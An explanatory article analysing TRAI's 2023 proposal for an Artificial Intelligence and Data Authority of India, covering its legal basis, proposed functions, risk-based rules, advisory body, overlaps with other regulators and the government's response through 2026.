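# The Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority of India (AIDAI) Proposed by TRAI

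## Why a telecom regulator proposed an authority for all AI

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority of India (AIDAI) is a proposed regulator for artificial intelligence and data. On 20 July 2023, the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI), which regulates telecom and broadcasting companies, recommended that the government create it immediately. TRAI wanted an independent statutory authority, created by an act of parliament that also sets its powers and limits. It would regulate uses of AI in every part of the economy, from bank lending to healthcare. As of December 2026, the authority does not exist.

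The proposal appears in TRAI's *Recommendations on Leveraging Artificial Intelligence and Big Data in Telecommunication Sector* (2023). The Department of Telecommunications (DoT) had requested the recommendations, asking how AI could improve telecom networks. Much of the document concerns telecoms, including ways to catch spam messages and fraudulent SIM cards, but TRAI also went well beyond DoT's question by proposing an authority for all AI.

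### What TRAI can order and what it can only advise

The Parliament of India established TRAI through *The Telecom Regulatory Authority of India Act, 1997*. Under section 11(1)(b), TRAI regulates telecom companies directly by enforcing their licence conditions, fixing the terms on which they connect their networks, and setting standards for quality of service. It can issue directions to make companies comply, but section 13 limits these to telecom service providers, so TRAI has no power to tell a bank or a hospital what software it may use.

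Section 11(1)(a) lets TRAI make recommendations, at the government's request or on its own initiative, on eight matters such as new operators, competition and the management of radio spectrum. The broadest is "any other matter relatable to telecommunication industry in general". Proposing an authority over AI in schools or hospitals stretches even that wording. This matters less than it would if TRAI were issuing an order, because the Parliament of India provided that these recommendations "shall not be binding upon the Central Government".

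If the government's first view is that it cannot accept a recommendation, or that the recommendation needs changes, it must refer the matter back to TRAI. TRAI may reply within 15 days, and the government then makes the final decision. It is debatable whether this duty covers advice on a subject like AI, because the clause follows several others about new telecom licences and uses the phrase "that recommendation". Section 11 also sets no deadline for the government to form its first view, so a recommendation can go a long time without a formal answer.

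### From telecom networks to every sector

DoT wrote to TRAI on 6 June 2019 about a single provision of the National Digital Communications Policy of 2018, on using AI and big data to improve "overall quality of service, spectrum management, network security and reliability". These are all part of running telecom networks. TRAI held a two-day online conference on the subject in August 2020 and opened a public consultation on 5 August 2022.

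In its *Consultation Paper on Leveraging Artificial Intelligence and Big Data in Telecommunication Sector* (2022), TRAI acknowledged that DoT's request was mainly about telecoms, but it also invited comments on how telecoms could help other industries use AI. It reasoned that future networks would supply computing power and storage as well as connections, and would help develop and run AI models for their customers.

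The larger step came in the chapter on risks. TRAI suggested there that each sector's regulator could deal with the risks peculiar to its sector, while a common framework could deal with risks that arise everywhere. For this purpose India might require "an authority or a body or an institution", and probably a new law. The paper ended with 40 questions, and some of them took up this idea:

- Question 11 asked whether India needed a body, either for telecoms or for all sectors, to check compliance with AI requirements.
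- Question 12 asked whether such a body could rest on an existing law or would need a new one.
- Question 17 asked whether the same body should also oversee the collection, cataloguing and storage of data.

NASSCOM (2022), India's software industry association, told its members in September that the paper combined questions about regulating AI across sectors with questions specific to one sector.

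TRAI counted 22 comments and one counter-comment. Its web page for the consultation (2022) gives 4 November 2022 as the closing date and names 20 of the commenters: six telecom operators, five trade associations, seven companies and other organisations (among them Intel, Qualcomm and the payments company Paytm) and two individuals. The list includes no hospitals or consumer organisations. This range of respondents is natural for a consultation on telecom networks but narrow for one on AI in the whole economy.

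OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, a few weeks after comments closed, so the written objections to a new body all date from before AI became a subject of general public concern. TRAI observed that the debate over regulation had picked up pace since the release. It held an open discussion online on 17 February 2023 and published its recommendations five months later.

TRAI (2023) told the Ministry of Communications in its covering letter that AI affects all sectors and that a framework for telecoms "cannot be treated in isolation". In a press release the same day, TRAI (2023) gave the same reason and described the consultation as having included issues "covering all sectors". The scope stated in 2022 was narrower, covering the part that telecoms could play in other sectors, although the questions about risks and about a new body were general.

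### The argument for a single authority

TRAI set out its reasoning in paragraphs 2.60 to 2.81 of the recommendations, beginning with the harm AI can do. Data on creditworthiness can reflect caste, gender or income, and a system trained on it may treat some groups unfairly. Designers cannot be sure how their systems will behave, and companies often keep their algorithms secret, which makes it hard for people to contest decisions about their housing, education or health. Governments can use AI to watch their citizens, and AI makes convincing forgeries and mass disinformation easier to produce. TRAI added warnings from the physicist Stephen Hawking and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, and quoted the open letter of March 2023 that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.

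This list has a weakness as grounds for immediate action in India, because it contains no case of harm there and no estimate of how often such harm occurs. TRAI came closest to a local reason when it argued that safeguards are more pressing because India uses digital technology to deliver public services to a very large number of people.

TRAI then asked whether industry could regulate itself. It gave companies and engineers some credit, citing an ethics initiative that the engineering society IEEE launched in 2016 and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit started by large technology companies. But it objected that a government cannot directly enforce voluntary codes and struggles to check whether companies follow them. It quoted Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, who doubted in 2020 that any industry had ever "successfully regulated itself entirely". This argument for binding rules seems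 sound, but it leaves open who should write and enforce them.

TRAI's case for a new body depends heavily on one paragraph, 2.78. There TRAI argued that AI applications cross the boundaries between industries and between government agencies, and that many of the risks lie outside the jurisdiction of any existing regulator. Its examples were relationships between humans and machines, biased algorithms, and "existential risks from future super-intelligence".

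Superintelligence is a fair example, since it is hard to name an Indian regulator responsible for it. Biased algorithms are a poor example, because a biased lending model falls under banking and a biased diagnostic tool under medicine, and both fields already have their own authorities. TRAI had listed some of the existing authorities' work on AI a few pages earlier. The securities regulator, SEBI, introduced reporting requirements in 2019 for the AI systems that brokers, stock exchanges and mutual funds use, and the Indian Council of Medical Research issued ethical guidelines for AI in healthcare in June 2023. TRAI had also quoted NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, which held in 2021 that existing regulation could continue to cover AI in each field "for the time being". TRAI did not try to establish where existing regulators' powers end, which it needed to do to show that a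 new body was necessary.

The conclusion is also much firmer than the paragraph before it. At the end of paragraph 2.78, TRAI wrote that regulation across sectors "could be a possible option", but in paragraph 2.79 it found an "urgent need" for such regulation and wanted the statutory authority "established immediately". Common rules do not require a common regulator, because existing regulators could each apply the same principles. TRAI knew of this arrangement from its review of British policy.

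TRAI made a stronger argument for a single body later, when it discussed data. AI developers need data that central ministries, state governments, local bodies and private companies hold separately. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which leads the government's AI policy, had proposed an Indian Data Management Office to standardise how ministries handle data. TRAI thought that only an independent authority could bring so many owners onto one platform under common rules. A single body is clearly appealing for this kind of coordination, but TRAI did not explain why state governments would cooperate more readily with an independent regulator than with a ministry.

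### The data council that became an AI authority

The authority has "data" in its name because TRAI built it on an earlier proposal for a data council. On 18 November 2022, two weeks after the AI consultation closed, TRAI recommended a statutory Data Digitization and Monetization Council (DDMC). The council would decide which records India should digitise first, and draw up policies and incentives for sharing data and earning money from it. It would also define how organisations should use AI in processing data, set a framework for the ethical use of data by government and companies, and study the effects of new technologies on data ethics.

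In July 2023 TRAI pointed to this overlap and proposed renaming the council AIDAI and expanding its functions, arguing that too many statutory bodies would cause confusion. For the same reason, it suggested that TRAI itself do the authority's work. Neither body existed yet, so TRAI was merging two proposals. The merger would avoid some duplication, but it would also make one body responsible both for encouraging companies to share and sell data and for restricting what they do with it, and these jobs may conflict.

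### Objections to a new body

TRAI summarised the responses without names or totals, using phrases such as "some stakeholders" and "a few", so the balance of opinion is hard to judge. Some respondents argued that privacy and security risks arise wherever a digital business uses data, not only in AI. They thought it too early to prescribe measures, and one of them wanted a regulator to step in only after a demonstrable market failure. Many wanted India to pass a data protection law before it created any framework for sharing data. Others worried about the cost of overlapping institutions, and one preferred a coordination mechanism to a regulator.

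Some respondents did support the proposal, agreeing that the body described in question 11 could also manage data, and one thought all sectors should share a common body.

In *RJIL's Comments on TRAI's Consultation Paper* (2022), Reliance Jio, one of India's largest mobile operators, saw "no need for creation of a specific AI regulator". It considered legislation premature and feared that it would stifle innovation. Jio thought that telecom companies' licence conditions and existing rules on consumer protection, cyber-security and competition would deal with most of the risks in its own sector. Elsewhere, it wanted existing regulators to respond to AI in the fields they already knew. It also asked for a systematic review of how far existing laws could protect people from unfair uses of AI.

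Reliance Jio proposed a "Multi-Stakeholder Body" instead of a regulator. This would be a non-statutory committee of independent experts that would write principles for responsible AI and advise the government and sector regulators. Jio wanted TRAI to hold back its recommendations until this body had done its work. It also wanted TRAI to wait for a new data protection bill, since the government had just withdrawn the previous one.

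Jio had an interest in the outcome because TRAI regulates it and it holds a great deal of customer data. But it accepted light regulation in proportion to risk, and thought some uses of AI, such as administrative decisions by the state, might need their own laws. It also suggested an executive body with the power to check whether organisations that request shared data can keep it secure.

TRAI addressed some of these objections. It agreed that a data protection law was essential and repeated its own 2018 privacy recommendations, but it did not agree to wait for the law. This objection became much weaker when Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in August 2023, within a month of TRAI's recommendations. On innovation, TRAI proposed strict legal duties only for high-risk uses that directly affect people, with few rules or none where the risk is minimal. This is close to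 the risk-based approach that Jio had requested.

TRAI also adopted the idea of a Multi Stakeholder Body but changed its purpose. Jio had suggested an expert committee as an alternative to a new regulator, but TRAI proposed that the body advise the new regulator. TRAI credited the suggestion to "many stakeholders", though in its own summary of the comments it attributed the non-statutory version to "a few".

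TRAI did not really answer those who wanted proof of a gap in existing law before India created a new regulator. Both sides accepted that the effects of AI were uncertain, but they disagreed about the burden of proof. Jio and others saw the uncertainty as a reason to wait until specific problems appeared, while TRAI thought that unpredictable effects that might reach a large number of citizens called for rules in advance. Jio had proposed a review of existing laws, which would have given both sides firmer evidence, but TRAI recommended the authority without one.

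## What the authority would do and who would advise it

TRAI listed 25 functions for the authority under three headings in paragraph 2.129 of its recommendations. Six are "regulation making functions", twelve are "recommendatory functions", and seven are "other functions" that the authority "may take up". The headings do not reliably show how much power each function would carry, so the table groups the functions by kind of work. A "use case" here means a particular application of AI, such as deciding on loans.

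| Kind of work | Functions | TRAI's heading |
|---|---|---|
| Writing binding rules | Frame regulations on AI, including its responsible use; define principles of responsible AI and how they apply to use cases according to risk; ensure that the principles apply at every stage from design to later refinement; regulate any other aspect of AI for orderly growth and consumer protection | Regulation making |
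| Drafting models for others to adopt | Write a model governance framework for organisations that deploy AI; write model ethical codes for public and private bodies | Regulation making |
| Advising on enforcement, testing and capacity | Monitor and make recommendations on the enforcement framework; coordinate the accreditation of testing laboratories; evaluate needs for skills and infrastructure; facilitate the adoption of new AI technologies | Recommendatory |
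| Organising data | Decide what to digitise first and by when; oversee all digitisation, sharing and monetisation of data; define how organisations use AI in processing data; set a framework for the ethical use of data; study new technologies and issue rules or guidelines on data ethics; bring state governments and local bodies into national data policy; bring in private companies; set common terms for sharing government data | Recommendatory |
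| Running trials and working with others | Set up regulatory sandboxes; work with standards bodies; work with sector regulators and ministries; work with international regulators; connect industry with universities; raise public awareness; share good practice | Other |

The core of the proposal is the power to write regulations, which could reach any business that uses software to make decisions. TRAI seems to have taken the aims of these regulations, orderly growth and consumer protection, from its own founding statute, where they apply only to telecoms.

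The legal definition of AI would determine who has to obey the authority, so a statute would need a tighter definition than the one TRAI used for its recommendations. TRAI described AI as "a set of widely different technologies" that approximate some aspect of human cognition, using machine learning and modern data techniques. Many respondents thought a precise definition was unnecessary at this stage.

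### Data functions

The data functions look out of place in a list of recommendations. An adviser does not normally "fix timeframes" or issue rules, and "apex body to oversee all issues" seems to describe an institution that makes final decisions. The most likely explanation is careless drafting, since TRAI copied five of these functions from its earlier proposal for a data council, which had not separated binding powers from advisory ones. If Parliament followed the wording of the functions rather than the heading, the authority could set a deadline for a ministry to digitise its records instead of only suggesting one.

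TRAI added three functions on data sharing. Paragraph 2.129 refers to the "creation" of a national mechanism and common frameworks, but under paragraphs 2.135 and 2.136 the authority would recommend them to the government. One would bring state governments and local bodies into the national policy on data governance. Another would help private companies and public bodies digitise, share and sell their data. The last would open government data to industry, universities, research centres and start-ups. All three would have to comply with privacy law.

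An advisory role may be too weak to get data shared, judging by TRAI's account of an earlier policy. India has had a National Data Sharing and Accessibility Policy since 2012, and a public portal for government data. TRAI complained that the policy had no clear legal mandate or means of enforcement, relied on ministries to volunteer their data, and set no standard formats. The portal had no data from state governments, local bodies or private companies. An authority that could only make recommendations would also have to rely on voluntary sharing. TRAI hoped that the chance to earn money from data would encourage it. That might work for a company with valuable records, but it is less clear why a company would share data that gives it an advantage over competitors.

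### Laboratories and sandboxes

TRAI wanted buyers of AI systems to have independent evidence that the systems work. The authority would coordinate and advise. Standards would be written, and laboratories would test products against them and certify the results. TRAI suggested that the Telecommunication Engineering Centre, which already handles standards and testing for telecom equipment under DoT, could accredit the laboratories. Healthcare, cars and some other fields would need their own arrangements, with their regulators involved.

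Many respondents thought accreditation premature, and one feared it would keep start-ups out of the market. Another suggested a voluntary quality mark like the one the Bureau of Indian Standards issues for consumer goods. TRAI did not decide between voluntary and compulsory testing. It also did not connect the laboratories to its rules for high-risk systems, although the laboratories are an obvious place to test such systems before release.

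A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which a company can test a product under fewer rules than usual. TRAI wanted the authority to permit sandboxes when needed, because new products often do not fully comply with existing rules. The authority could presumably relax its own regulations for a trial, but other regulators would enforce many of the rules that stood in the way. A start-up testing an automated lender, for example, might need an exemption from banking rules. TRAI proposed that the authority work with sector regulators, but did not propose giving it the power to waive their requirements.

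### Rules according to risk

TRAI wanted the authority to regulate uses of AI instead of the underlying technology. It feared that identical requirements for every system would hold back innovation, since many small firms could not meet them. But it considered strict rules essential where a system's output affects people, as when a bank refuses someone credit. Paragraph 2.85 of the recommendations describes three levels:

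- High-risk uses include systems in law enforcement, education, employment, credit and healthcare. They would have to meet mandatory requirements before deployment.
- Limited-risk uses, such as talking to a chatbot, would carry lighter duties such as transparency.
- Uses with minimal or no risk would face very few rules or none.

TRAI set a standard for high-risk systems that nobody could meet. It wrote that companies should not deploy them "without being fully sure that they are safe and ethical", although it had argued earlier that designers cannot be sure how AI systems will behave. A workable law would have to require something less than certainty, such as a maximum error rate in specified tests.

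TRAI then proposed five principles of responsible AI, using the headings that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, adopted in 2019. It suggested applying them as follows:

| Principle of responsible AI | High-risk use cases (such as a system dealing with the health of the public) | Low-risk use cases (such as a chatbot) |
|---|---|---|
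| Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Yes | |
| Human-centred values and fairness | Yes | |
| Transparency and explainability | Yes | Yes |
| Robustness, security and safety | Yes | |
| Accountability | Yes | |

In the OECD's version, transparency includes telling people when they are dealing with an AI system and helping those affected understand and challenge the result. Robustness means that the system works properly and safely throughout its life. Accountability means that the organisations involved are responsible, according to their roles, for making sure it does.

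The matrix has two levels of risk but the text has three, so it is unclear how a spam filter would be regulated. It might face no rules as a minimal-risk use, or a transparency duty as a low-risk one. TRAI called the matrix "only suggestive" and expected the authority to develop it through its own assessment, expert advice, foreign experience and public consultation. TRAI's press release lists all 25 functions but omits the matrix.

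### A chatbot that gives medical advice

Suppose a patient asks a general-purpose chatbot whether to stop taking a prescribed blood pressure drug. A chatbot is TRAI's example of low risk, so only transparency and explainability would apply. The company would have to make clear that the patient is talking to a machine, and perhaps give some account of how it produces its answers, but it would not have to check that the advice is safe. However, the patient is making a health decision, and health is TRAI's example of high risk. If the authority treated the case as high risk, all five principles would apply and the company would have to comply before release.

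A chatbot's duties depend on what the authority classifies. If it classifies products, the chatbot remains low-risk however many patients consult it, while a hospital's symptom checker that runs on the same model is subject to all the high-risk duties. If it classifies each use separately, the duties match the risk more closely, but the company cannot know before release everything that people will ask. The authority could instead classify a product by its most dangerous foreseeable use. This would cover medical questions, but it would also make almost every general chatbot high-risk, including the kind that TRAI gave as an example of low risk.

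Foreseeable use seems the best of these tests, and it has some support in the principles. The OECD's wording on robustness, which TRAI quoted, covers "foreseeable use or misuse". People will predictably ask chatbots about their health, yet the matrix removes the robustness principle for chatbots.

The difficulty arises because the scheme suits systems built for one purpose. A few respondents had told TRAI that AI systems are in practice "domain-specific" and not "general purpose", but general chatbots had become popular by the time it published its recommendations. TRAI discussed foundation models, the large models that can perform many different tasks, but decided that they needed no separate regulation for the time being because the general framework would cover them. It left the authority to review the matter. The classification of general-purpose systems is therefore more important, since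 the general framework would be the only protection.

### Who classifies a system, and who is responsible for it

Under the proposal, the authority would define the principles and say how they apply to different uses. TRAI did not say who would decide which category a system belongs in. It might be the developer, the authority, a sector regulator or a laboratory. Self-assessment would be much cheaper, but it would give companies a reason to understate the risk.

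TRAI comes closest to defining high risk when it refers to uses that "directly impact humans". This is too broad, because a loan decision and a film recommendation both affect people directly. TRAI did not say how severe, likely or irreversible a harm must be, or how many people it must affect. One respondent had asked for a standard method of assessing risk in every sector, and others had proposed a narrower test based on access to things like food, water, healthcare and credit. TRAI's examples are also of different kinds. Refusing credit is a use, healthcare is a field, and facial recognition is a technique that can unlock a phone or help the police follow a crowd.

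TRAI also did not divide duties between the developer who builds a system and the deployer who uses it. It wanted the principles to apply during design, development, validation, deployment, monitoring and refinement, which suggests duties for both. Its discussion of accreditation clearly distinguished the two, noting that deployers need reliable evidence from developers before they buy, but its risk rules did not. If a hospital adds a general chatbot to its website, the hospital has chosen the medical use, but the developer controls most of the chatbot's behaviour. A law that placed the whole duty on the hospital would require it to guarantee something it cannot inspect, while placing it all on the developer would make the developer answerable for uses it may not know about.

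### Enforcement

TRAI said surprisingly little about enforcement, given that it had rejected voluntary codes because a government cannot directly enforce them. The authority's only function on the subject is "monitoring and making recommendations on the enforcement framework on AI applications". TRAI did not propose giving the authority power to inspect companies, impose penalties or issue licences, nor did it propose a right to appeal the authority's decisions.

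If a hospital used a diagnostic tool without the required checks, the authority could have written the regulation that the hospital broke, and it could advise the government on how to enforce it. But none of its listed functions would let it demand the test results, stop the hospital from using the tool or fine the hospital. If the authority did order the hospital to stop, the hospital would not know where to appeal.

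The law on telecoms is far more complete. Under section 12 of its founding Act, TRAI can demand information from any service provider, appoint people to inquire into the provider's affairs, and send officers to inspect the provider's accounts and documents. Other sections provide for binding directions, penalties for disobeying them, and appeals to a specialist tribunal and then the Supreme Court.

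The most generous reading is that TRAI was writing an outline and expected Parliament to add these powers. It did refer to a later stage of "defining powers and functions". It also preferred to do the authority's work itself under an amended version of its Act, which would have given lawmakers existing powers to adapt. Those powers would still need substantial changes, because the inspection powers apply only to telecom service providers, and inspectors would learn little about a biased model from a company's accounts. They would need test records, and probably the right to run their own tests.

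If high-risk systems must comply before deployment, someone has to either check them or accept the company's word. Licensing would require a large technical staff and could delay useful products, while a signed declaration would cost little but prevent much less harm. TRAI did not choose between them. That choice is too basic to leave until later, because the authority's cost and the safety it would provide are hard to estimate without it.

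### The Multi Stakeholder Body

TRAI was more precise about the authority's advisers than about the authority itself. It did not say how many members the authority would have, who would appoint them or when the government could remove them. These details matter for a body meant to be independent. India's Parliament settled all three for TRAI in the 1997 Act.

The advisers would form the Multi Stakeholder Body (MSB), which the government would set up. TRAI named six government departments without giving a number of seats for each. If each has one, the MSB would have between 14 and 16 members:

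| Members | Seats | Share of 14 | Share of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departments of Telecommunications, of Science and Technology, and for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade; Ministries of Information and Broadcasting, of Electronics and Information Technology, and of Home Affairs | 6 | 43% | 37.5% |
| Industry | 4 | 29% | 25% |
| Academic and research institutes working on AI | 2 | 14% | 12.5% |
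| A legal expert and a cyber security expert | 2 | 14% | 12.5% |
| Any other suitable members | 0 to 2 | 0% | 12.5% |

Government and industry would together hold 71% of the seats on the smaller body and 62.5% on the larger one. TRAI reserved no seat for consumers, civil society groups or sector regulators. The government could give them the two open seats but would not be required to.

The choice of departments also fits the risk rules poorly. Two of the six deal with communications, as might be expected in a proposal from a telecom and broadcasting regulator. The ministries for health, finance, education and labour have no seats, although TRAI placed healthcare, credit, education and employment among the high-risk fields. Law enforcement is on the same list, and the Home Ministry, which oversees the central police forces, has a seat. The MSB would therefore get advice from a user of police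 AI, but no guaranteed advice from the people such AI affects.

The MSB could invite other central ministries and state governments to attend when it discusses their subjects. That would help with health or education, but invitees have less influence than permanent members over what a committee discusses. State governments have an especially strong case for permanent membership, because the authority would need their cooperation on data. TRAI included state representatives in its 2022 plan for the data council.

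Open consultation would make up for some of these gaps. TRAI recommended that the authority consult stakeholders openly on "all regulatory decisions and recommendations", which is more specific than the general duty of transparency in TRAI's own Act. A consumer group or a hospital could then object to a draft rule without a seat on the MSB. This is probably a more important safeguard than an extra place on an advisory committee.

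However, public consultation works only if the people affected take part. TRAI's consultation on AI was open to everyone, yet no consumer organisation was among the named commenters. Large companies can pay staff to answer a paper with dozens of questions, but few patients' groups or borrowers can. A reserved seat would guarantee that at least one person represented those affected while the authority was still forming its views.

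The duty to consult might also be too broad. TRAI took almost a year to go from its consultation paper to its recommendations. That pace may be acceptable for a general regulation, but not for a decision on whether one hospital may use one diagnostic tool. The law would need to separate general rules, which deserve full consultation, from individual cases, where publishing the decision with reasons might be enough. TRAI did not ask the authority to publish the MSB's advice or to explain any decision to reject it. Without that requirement, outsiders could not tell how far the four industry members had shaped a rule before the public saw it.

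## Its place among India's ministries and regulators

TRAI was inconsistent about who would run the authority. Paragraph 2.126 of its recommendations called for an "independent statutory authority", but the next paragraph recommended that the authority's work "be entrusted to TRAI" through changes to the TRAI Act. Paragraph 2.131 then proposed making MeitY the administrative ministry for AI, responsible to the government and Parliament for the subject.

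These recommendations can be reconciled because TRAI is itself a statutory body. AIDAI could be little more than a new name for TRAI's work on AI, in which case Parliament would not create a new organisation. But AIDAI would then be only as independent as TRAI. TRAI was also recommending an increase in its own powers, so its warning about having too many statutory bodies deserves some caution.

### A separate authority or a larger TRAI

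Under TRAI's founding Act, the central government appoints the chairperson and up to four other members, for terms of no more than three years. It can remove them only on limited grounds, such as insolvency, a serious criminal conviction or abuse of office. This protects members from dismissal over an unpopular decision, but because terms are short, the government soon chooses their successors. Members may also hope for a government job afterwards. The Act barred them from taking one until 2014, when Parliament relaxed the rule so that a former TRAI chairman, Nripendra Misra, could become the prime minister's principal secretary.

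Section 25 of the Act further limits TRAI's independence. TRAI must follow the government's written directions on policy, and the government has the final say on what counts as policy. This matters for AI because the state is a major user of it. If TRAI drafted strict rules on police use of facial recognition, the government could call the matter policy and direct TRAI to drop them. The government would only have to hear TRAI's views first, as far as practicable.

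A separate authority might face the same limit, since the laws on the securities regulator (SEBI) and the central bank (RBI) also let the government issue directions to them. But Parliament could write stronger protections into a new act, such as longer terms or a selection panel with members from outside government.

A separate authority would also find it easier to recruit people with the right expertise. TRAI's members must have experience in telecommunications, industry, finance, accountancy, law, management or consumer affairs. The list leaves out computing and medicine, and five people could not cover every field that uses AI. To show it was prepared, TRAI said it had sent many officers on courses about AI and 5G and had held two workshops on the metaverse in 2022, but these would not equip the officers to judge whether a diagnostic tool is safe.

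The best argument for using TRAI is speed, because it already has staff, procedures and a specialist tribunal to hear appeals against its decisions. New regulators take a long time to set up in India. Parliament passed the data protection law in August 2023, but the government did not notify the rules for the new Data Protection Board until November 2025. If the need was as urgent as TRAI thought, placing the authority inside TRAI temporarily would have been a reasonable compromise, but TRAI did not describe the arrangement as temporary.

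### Two ministries

TRAI works with the Ministry of Communications, which includes DoT, on telecoms, and with the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting on television and radio. If it also regulated AI, it would work with MeitY on that subject. A policy direction from one ministry could affect another's subject. For example, an instruction about AI in customer service would also apply to telecom companies.

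The division also complicated the government's response. TRAI addressed its covering letter to the Secretary of the Ministry of Communications, although MeitY would have had to support any new law on AI. Ashwini Vaishnaw headed both ministries at the time. Since June 2024 they have had different ministers, so two politicians would now have to agree on the proposal, and the MeitY minister would be giving another ministry's regulator a large role in his own field.

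MeitY is a natural choice as administrative ministry because of its technical knowledge, but it also promotes the AI industry. It runs the IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024 with a budget of about 104 billion rupees, partly to pay for computing power and Indian AI models. A ministry that has funded a model has a reason to want lenient rules for it. This is a good reason to keep the authority at some distance from MeitY, whichever organisation performs the authority's functions.

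### Overlaps with existing bodies

The authority would share its field with at least four other bodies that either exist or were already in planning in July 2023:

| Body | Its work on AI or data | Overlap with the authority |
|---|---|---|
| SEBI, the securities regulator | Since 2019, has required brokers, exchanges and mutual funds to report the AI systems they use, in order to build an inventory and guide later policy | Regulating AI use cases in finance |
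| Indian Council of Medical Research | In June 2023, issued ten ethical principles for AI in biomedical research and healthcare, including safety, accountability and data privacy | Writing model ethical codes and principles of responsible AI |
| India Data Management Office, proposed by MeitY in May 2022 | Would standardise how ministries manage data, and add non-personal data from ministries and companies to a national collection | Almost all of the data-sharing functions |
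| Data Protection Board, under the law of August 2023 | Investigates breaches of the law on personal data and imposes penalties of up to 2.5 billion rupees | Setting a framework for the ethical use of data |

TRAI meant the proposed authority to overlap with the data office. One respondent had warned of duplication, but TRAI concluded that an independent statutory body should do the office's work. MeitY would therefore have lost its planned office and become the administrative ministry for the field in which the office's replacement worked. MeitY seems to have had little reason to welcome this.

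MeitY has since continued to work on data sharing itself. On 31 October 2026 its secretary, S. Krishnan, launched a handbook on sharing data for AI training while protecting privacy, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt rolls out data-sharing framework to boost AI training while protecting privacy* (2026). The handbook is close to the common framework that TRAI wanted the authority to recommend.

TRAI wanted the authority to write rules but gave it no power to fine companies. The Data Protection Board would be a useful partner because it can impose fines, though it cannot write general rules itself. Its powers cover only personal data, however, so it could not punish a hospital for using an unsafe diagnostic tool that did not violate patients' privacy.

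The data protection law also lets the central government exempt its own agencies on grounds such as state security and public order. An exempt police force would not have to answer to the Board for how its AI systems use personal data. An AI authority could oversee that use, unless the government issued a policy direction to stop it.

### Who would prevail in a conflict

TRAI addressed these overlaps through a single function, "collaborating with sectoral regulators and vertical ministries". This may be enough when regulators agree, but TRAI did not say which rule would prevail if they conflicted. For example, if the authority required lenders to explain every loan that an AI system refused, while RBI told banks to keep their fraud detection methods secret, a bank that refused a loan on suspicion of fraud could not obey both.

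India has had disputes like this before. In April 2010 SEBI barred 14 insurers from selling certain products that combined life insurance with investment unless they registered with SEBI. The insurance regulator told the insurers to ignore the order. Both regulators dealt with the same ministry, but cooperation failed, and two months later the government ended the dispute with an emergency law that put the products under the insurance regulator. The government also created a committee under the finance minister to settle similar disputes.

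In a later case, Reliance Jio complained that older operators had not given it enough connections to their networks, and the Competition Commission ordered an investigation. In 2018 the Supreme Court decided that the Commission had to wait until TRAI had settled the telecom questions. A court that applied the same reasoning to the bank might let RBI decide first, as the specialist in banking. But the authority could argue that it was the specialist in AI, and the outcome would depend heavily on how Parliament worded the authority's powers.

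A better law would settle in advance whose rules take precedence. The authority could set minimum standards, and sector regulators could add stricter ones. A named committee could decide cases where the rules conflict. This would protect people in fields without a strong regulator while leaving banking to the RBI. It would also give the authority less power over finance and medicine than TRAI's broad wording suggests.

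### NITI Aayog's alternative

NITI Aayog had proposed a simpler arrangement in 2021. As TRAI summarised it, sector regulators would continue to oversee AI in their own fields, partly to avoid conflicting guidelines. Scrutiny would grow with the risk of harm, and companies could regulate themselves where the risk was low. An independent, multidisciplinary Council for Ethics and Technology would advise the regulators, carry out research, and write model guidelines and procedures for ethical review. Reliance Jio similarly suggested a body to advise sector regulators.

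The Council would have had no rules of its own to enforce, so a bank would never face two competing orders. Regulators would also apply the principles to products they already understood. But some uses of AI have no obvious regulator. A company that sells software for screening job applicants may never deal with SEBI, RBI or a medical authority, and the Council could only publish advice about it. General-purpose chatbots are an even harder case because they give advice on health, money and law in the same conversation.

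The choice between the plans therefore depends on how much harmful AI use falls outside the remit of existing regulators, and TRAI had not established this. NITI Aayog's plan was easier to reverse, however, because an advisory council that proved too weak could later receive statutory powers, while taking powers away from a regulator is usually difficult.

### The government's response from 2023 to 2025

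The government had already shown little interest in an AI law when TRAI proposed AIDAI. MeitY told Parliament in April 2023 that it was not considering a law to regulate the growth of AI. That June its junior minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said the government would regulate AI to protect users from harm, as it would any other emerging technology. His position allowed for rules about particular harms but did not require a new authority.

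On 1 March 2024, MeitY sent online platforms an advisory telling them to get government permission before offering undertested AI models to Indian users. Start-ups and investors objected, and two weeks later MeitY replaced the advisory with a version that dropped the permission requirement. This episode supports TRAI's call for open consultation, which would probably have exposed the problem before MeitY issued the advisory.

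More than two years after TRAI published its recommendations, its chairman, Anil Kumar Lahoti, said the government was still reviewing them ("TRAI's AI recommendations under government review," *The Economic Times*, 23 August 2025). Lahoti also pointed to MeitY's projects with research institutions to test whether AI systems are reliable, another case of MeitY doing work close to what TRAI had planned for the authority.

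MeitY published the *India AI Governance Guidelines* on 5 November 2025. Some reports give a later date, including IANS's *TRAI releases draft guidelines on responsible use of AI in telecommunication networks* (2026), which places the release in February 2026, the month when India hosted an international AI summit. The guidelines took a position close to NITI Aayog's. They relied on existing laws and sector regulators, and found no need for a separate AI law at that stage. They also proposed three central institutions:

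- An AI Governance Group would coordinate policy across ministries and regulators.
- A Technology and Policy Expert Committee would advise the group.
- An AI Safety Institute would carry out research and test AI systems.

The expert committee resembles TRAI's Multi Stakeholder Body, except that it would advise a government group instead of an independent regulator. The guidelines' seven principles, which include trust, fairness and accountability, came from a committee that RBI appointed to study AI in finance. TRAI had expected a central authority to write principles for sector regulators to follow. Instead, a sector regulator's committee wrote the principles and the central government adopted them, which suggests that sector regulators can contribute more to general policy than TRAI assumed.

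### The AIGEG and the turn towards a law

In 2026 the government set up the Artificial Intelligence Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG). It may help ministries agree on AI policy, which would solve some of the problems TRAI identified. But it is part of the government, and Parliament has passed no AI law that would let it write binding rules for companies. It therefore lacks the independence and central power that TRAI wanted AIDAI to have.

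The government's view of legislation changed later that year. On 8 October 2026 Vaishnaw, still the minister for electronics and IT, promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month. The paper would form the basis of a "techno-legal" framework, Hindustan Times reported in *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026). A techno-legal framework combines legal duties with technical safeguards, such as labels embedded in AI-generated videos. Vaishnaw wanted the paper to focus on safety and was particularly worried about deepfakes, IANS reported in *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026).

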